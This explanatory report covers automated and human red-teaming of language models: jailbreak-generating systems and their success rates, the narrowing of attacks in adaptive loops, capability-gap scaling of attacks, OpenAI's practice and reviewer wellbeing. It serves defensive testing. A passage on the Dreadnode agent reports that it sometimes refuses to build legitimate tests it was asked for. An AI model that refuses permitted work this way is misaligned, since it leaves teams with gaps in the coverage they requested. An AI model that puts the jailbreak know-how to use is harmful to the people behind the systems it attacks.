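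People give Zhou and colleagues' system its risk categories or harmful requests, and they also supplied its first four attack methods. With all its methods, the system succeeded on 82% of requests against Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 67% for the best of the other systems tested. Without the first four, it still reached 78%, but the remaining methods drew on published research by people. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded on 69% of requests, below AutoDAN-Turbo's 76%, which contradicts Zhou and colleagues' claim of a higher rate on every target.

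The system reworks any new method that succeeds less than 30% of the time in a trial. This is a reasonable way to raise the success rate, but it could hold back a method that works on only one request in ten yet exposes a weakness no other method finds. Whoever sets the threshold could easily overlook this effect on coverage.

Dreadnode's agent automates still more of the process. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agent picks from more than 45 attack methods and 450 ways of transforming a message, writes and runs the attack program, and reports the results. In a test on Meta's Llama Scout, it carried out 674 attacks covering 68 goals in three hours.

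Dheekonda and colleagues report a success rate of about 85%, which matches 573 "findings" from 674 attacks. But they also list the outcomes as 401 full jailbreaks, 20 partial ones and 253 refusals. Unless some attacks produced more than one finding, at least 152 findings must have been refusals. The success rate based on the listed outcomes was 59.5%, or 62.5% with partial jailbreaks included. The same model served as attacker and judge, so the bank would want its own audit before relying on any of these rates.

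The claim that the agent cuts red teaming "from weeks to hours" comes from the vendor. Dheekonda and colleagues measured three hours with the agent, but they didn't measure how long red teaming takes without it, and they say a comprehensive assessment takes days. They also didn't compare the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's.

People using the agent set the goals, interpret the findings and decide which risks to accept. If they reclassify a finding, the software recalculates the totals. Checking all 674 attacks at two minutes each would take about 22 hours, more than seven times as long as running them. Help Net Security argues that the valuable skill therefore becomes triage, or deciding which of several hundred findings are real risks for a particular product.

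The agent can also leave out topics that a team asked it to test. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the agent sometimes refuses to build legitimate tests because the model running it classifies the goal as harmful. Teams should therefore check that the results cover every topic they requested.

### How the attacks narrow

A loop that learns from its successes can end up with many versions of a few attacks. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* tracks this loss of variety over 12 rounds. In each round, the software trained the attacker model twice, rewarding only successful attacks, and then trained the target to refuse those attacks.

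To measure the narrowing, let $d_b$ be the average distance in meaning between pairs of attacks aimed at behavior $b$. The share of the original variety that remains is

$$\text{ADR}=\frac{\sum_b d_b(\text{now})}{\sum_b d_b(\text{start})}.$$

The abbreviation stands for attack diversity retention. A value of 1 means no change, and 0.75 means that a quarter of the variety has gone. The three runs gave these results:

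| | Round 4 | Round 8 | Round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Run 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Run 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 |

Variety initially rose in two of the runs, to as much as 1.66 in Run 2. A team that checked only the first few rounds could have concluded there was no problem. Single readings were also unreliable, since Run 1 rose from 0.66 back to 0.83 within two training updates before falling again.

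The usual figures did not show that the attacks were becoming less varied. The share of attacks that worked during training rose from about 4% in the first three updates to about 40% in the last three. The attacks still covered every behavior, because the software named the behavior in each prompt. Similarly, the bank's messages could cover all ten of its topics in every round even if the messages on each topic came to use only one trick.

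The bank therefore needs to measure variety within each topic and compare it with the first round. It could also track the share of near-duplicates, the share of messages with the same opening words and the number of distinct seeds behind the successes. Another useful check is how evenly the successes are spread over different tactics. If the bank sorts them into eight tactics, and $q_k$ is the share using tactic $k$, then the normalized entropy is

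$$H=-\frac{1}{\ln 8}\sum_{k=1}^{8}q_k\ln q_k.$$

$H$ is 1 when all eight tactics are equally common and 0 when every success uses the same one. If one tactic accounts for 70% of successes and the others share the rest equally, $H$ is 0.57.

A follow-up paper, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), looked for the cause of the attacker's loss of variety. After 12 updates, the attacker model had kept 89% of its original variety when the target was also learning, but only 50% when the target never changed. Patching the target seems to delay the loss by making old attacks stop working, but it didn't prevent it.

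By the first update, successful attacks were already more similar to each other than attacks in the full batch were. Attacks that resembled earlier successes succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled earlier failures. Training on successes therefore pushes the attacker model towards a narrower range of attacks, and the updated model then generates the next batch. Tava ran each version only once, so chance could explain part of the gap between 89% and 50%, and Tava doesn't claim to have found a single cause.

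A judge picked the successful attacks in both studies. Bank staff who saved only working attacks as seeds would follow much the same rule, so similar narrowing seems likely, but neither study tested human choices. Staff could limit any one tactic to a fifth of the seeds and bring back some of the original seeds in each round.

Rewarding variety directly can also help. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) added a reward for attacks that differed from a reference set. The attacker model became slightly less successful on the kinds of task it had trained on but more successful on others, and its successful attacks were more varied. But with some settings, the reward made training collapse, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

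### When targets outgrow their attackers

More computing power won't help much if the attacker model is too weak for the target. Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models on 50 harmful requests, using four attack methods that imitate human red teamers. They first retrained the attacker models not to refuse. For each pair, they used the results of the most successful method and counted an attack on a request as successful if any of up to 25 attempts worked.

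They measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Attackers with higher scores succeeded more often, and success fell sharply once the target's score passed the attacker's. If $a$ is the attacker's score and $t$ the target's, both as fractions, the capability gap is

$$\delta=\ln\frac{a}{1-a}-\ln\frac{t}{1-t},$$

and the typical relationship across targets was

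$$\ln\frac{\text{ASR}}{1-\text{ASR}}=1.73\,\delta-0.79.$$

Panfilov and colleagues used this line to predict how well a human attacker would do, assuming that the person would score 89.8% on the test. The formula gives these predictions.

| Target's test score | Predicted success rate for the human attacker |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.7% |

These are extrapolations from language models, and no human took part. The forecast treats a person as an attacker with a fixed test score, but people learn between attempts and reuse tricks on new requests, as Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge. In Nasr and colleagues' prize competition, people succeeded where an automated search failed. The test score also only roughly predicts how well a target resists attacks. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores predicted, possibly because of heavier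 safety training.

The forecast applies most directly to people who write attacks by hand. Someone who selects and edits a strong attacker model's output can also use that model's capability, but nobody in the study worked that way. The more immediate lesson for the bank is that a chatbot can become easier to break without changing, because better attacker models keep appearing. The bank should repeat old tests whenever the chatbot changes, and occasionally with a newer attacker model even when it hasn't.

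OpenAI warned in 2024 that as models become more capable, people will need more knowledge to judge the risks of their outputs. A bank employee can recognise an unauthorised refund promise, but perhaps not a subtle flaw in a long explanation of derivatives. The bank needs specialists to review verdicts on such explanations, even if it no longer needs them to write attacks.

### How OpenAI divided the work

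OpenAI's account describes its practice in November 2024, which may have changed since. Internal teams set the first priorities based on earlier problems and the capabilities they expected the new model to have. Outside experts then refined or widened the scope. OpenAI also had to decide which version of the model to give the experts. Testing an early version without safeguards can reveal new risks, but not whether the planned safeguards will work.

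After a campaign, staff decided whether each example broke an existing policy or required a new one. They could then turn the results into automated tests for later models. This allows the experts' work to be reused over many runs, although the weaknesses the tests cover gradually become outdated.

In its automated research, OpenAI used a version of GPT-4 to generate forbidden goals and trained a separate model to attack the target. The attacker's reward combined scores from moderation models, rules specific to each goal and a bonus for differing from earlier attacks. Amazon had people choose the seeds for Nova, which gave them more influence over individual attacks.

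Researchers are still discussing how best to combine human expertise with automated methods. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026) announced a workshop on using human expertise at scale while protecting the people who provide it. Its agenda includes shared scenario libraries and ways to calibrate automated methods against expert judgement.

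### Fatigue and harmful text

Moving people from writing attacks to reading results makes their job more like content moderation, which has well-documented psychological risks. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that repeated exposure to traumatic material at work is among the diagnostic criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. Red teamers may also face a strain that moderators don't because, as *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) explains, they role-play with the model and help create the distressing material.

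*AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or did red teaming. People with more weekly hours of exposure reported worse sleep ($|r|=0.36$), and the link was somewhat stronger for daily hours of uninterrupted exposure ($|r|=0.43$). Nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare on average. The data are self-reported and come from a single point in time, so they can't show that exposure caused the poor sleep. Only nine participants did any red teaming.

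Those nine red teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week with such content, in sessions of about an hour and a half a day. At that rate, one person would need more than five weeks for the bank's 80 hours of review, and 28 weeks for the original 417 hours. A reviewer can get through 45 replies in an hour and a half. Assigning two people 40 hours each would finish the 80 hours in one week, but would expose them to far more than these red teamers reported. Many of the bank's transcripts would be harmless arguments about fees, so the comparison matters most for teams testing topics such as violence or self-harm.

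Machine-written attacks may relieve one kind of strain on red teamers. Zhang and colleagues found that people could feel worse about themselves the better they were at making a model produce harmful output. One red teamer who worked from a prepared list of prompts found it reassuring to think, "I didn't come up with this," though this is only one person's experience.

Long exposure to harmful content could also affect the verdicts. One worker in the interviews said that becoming hardened to it can cloud a person's judgement. A team can check for this by including in each session a few replies whose verdicts are already settled, and seeing whether accuracy on them drops towards the end.

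Ganguli and colleagues learned from earlier research and trust-and-safety professionals that strict quotas can add to the stress of working with harmful material. They advised paying reviewers for their time rather than by quota, and encouraged them to alternate with less harmful tasks. Workers in Zhang and colleagues' study also objected to targets based only on hours or volume, and preferred measures that accounted for the severity of the content. Everyone in the survey had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red teamers had used it.
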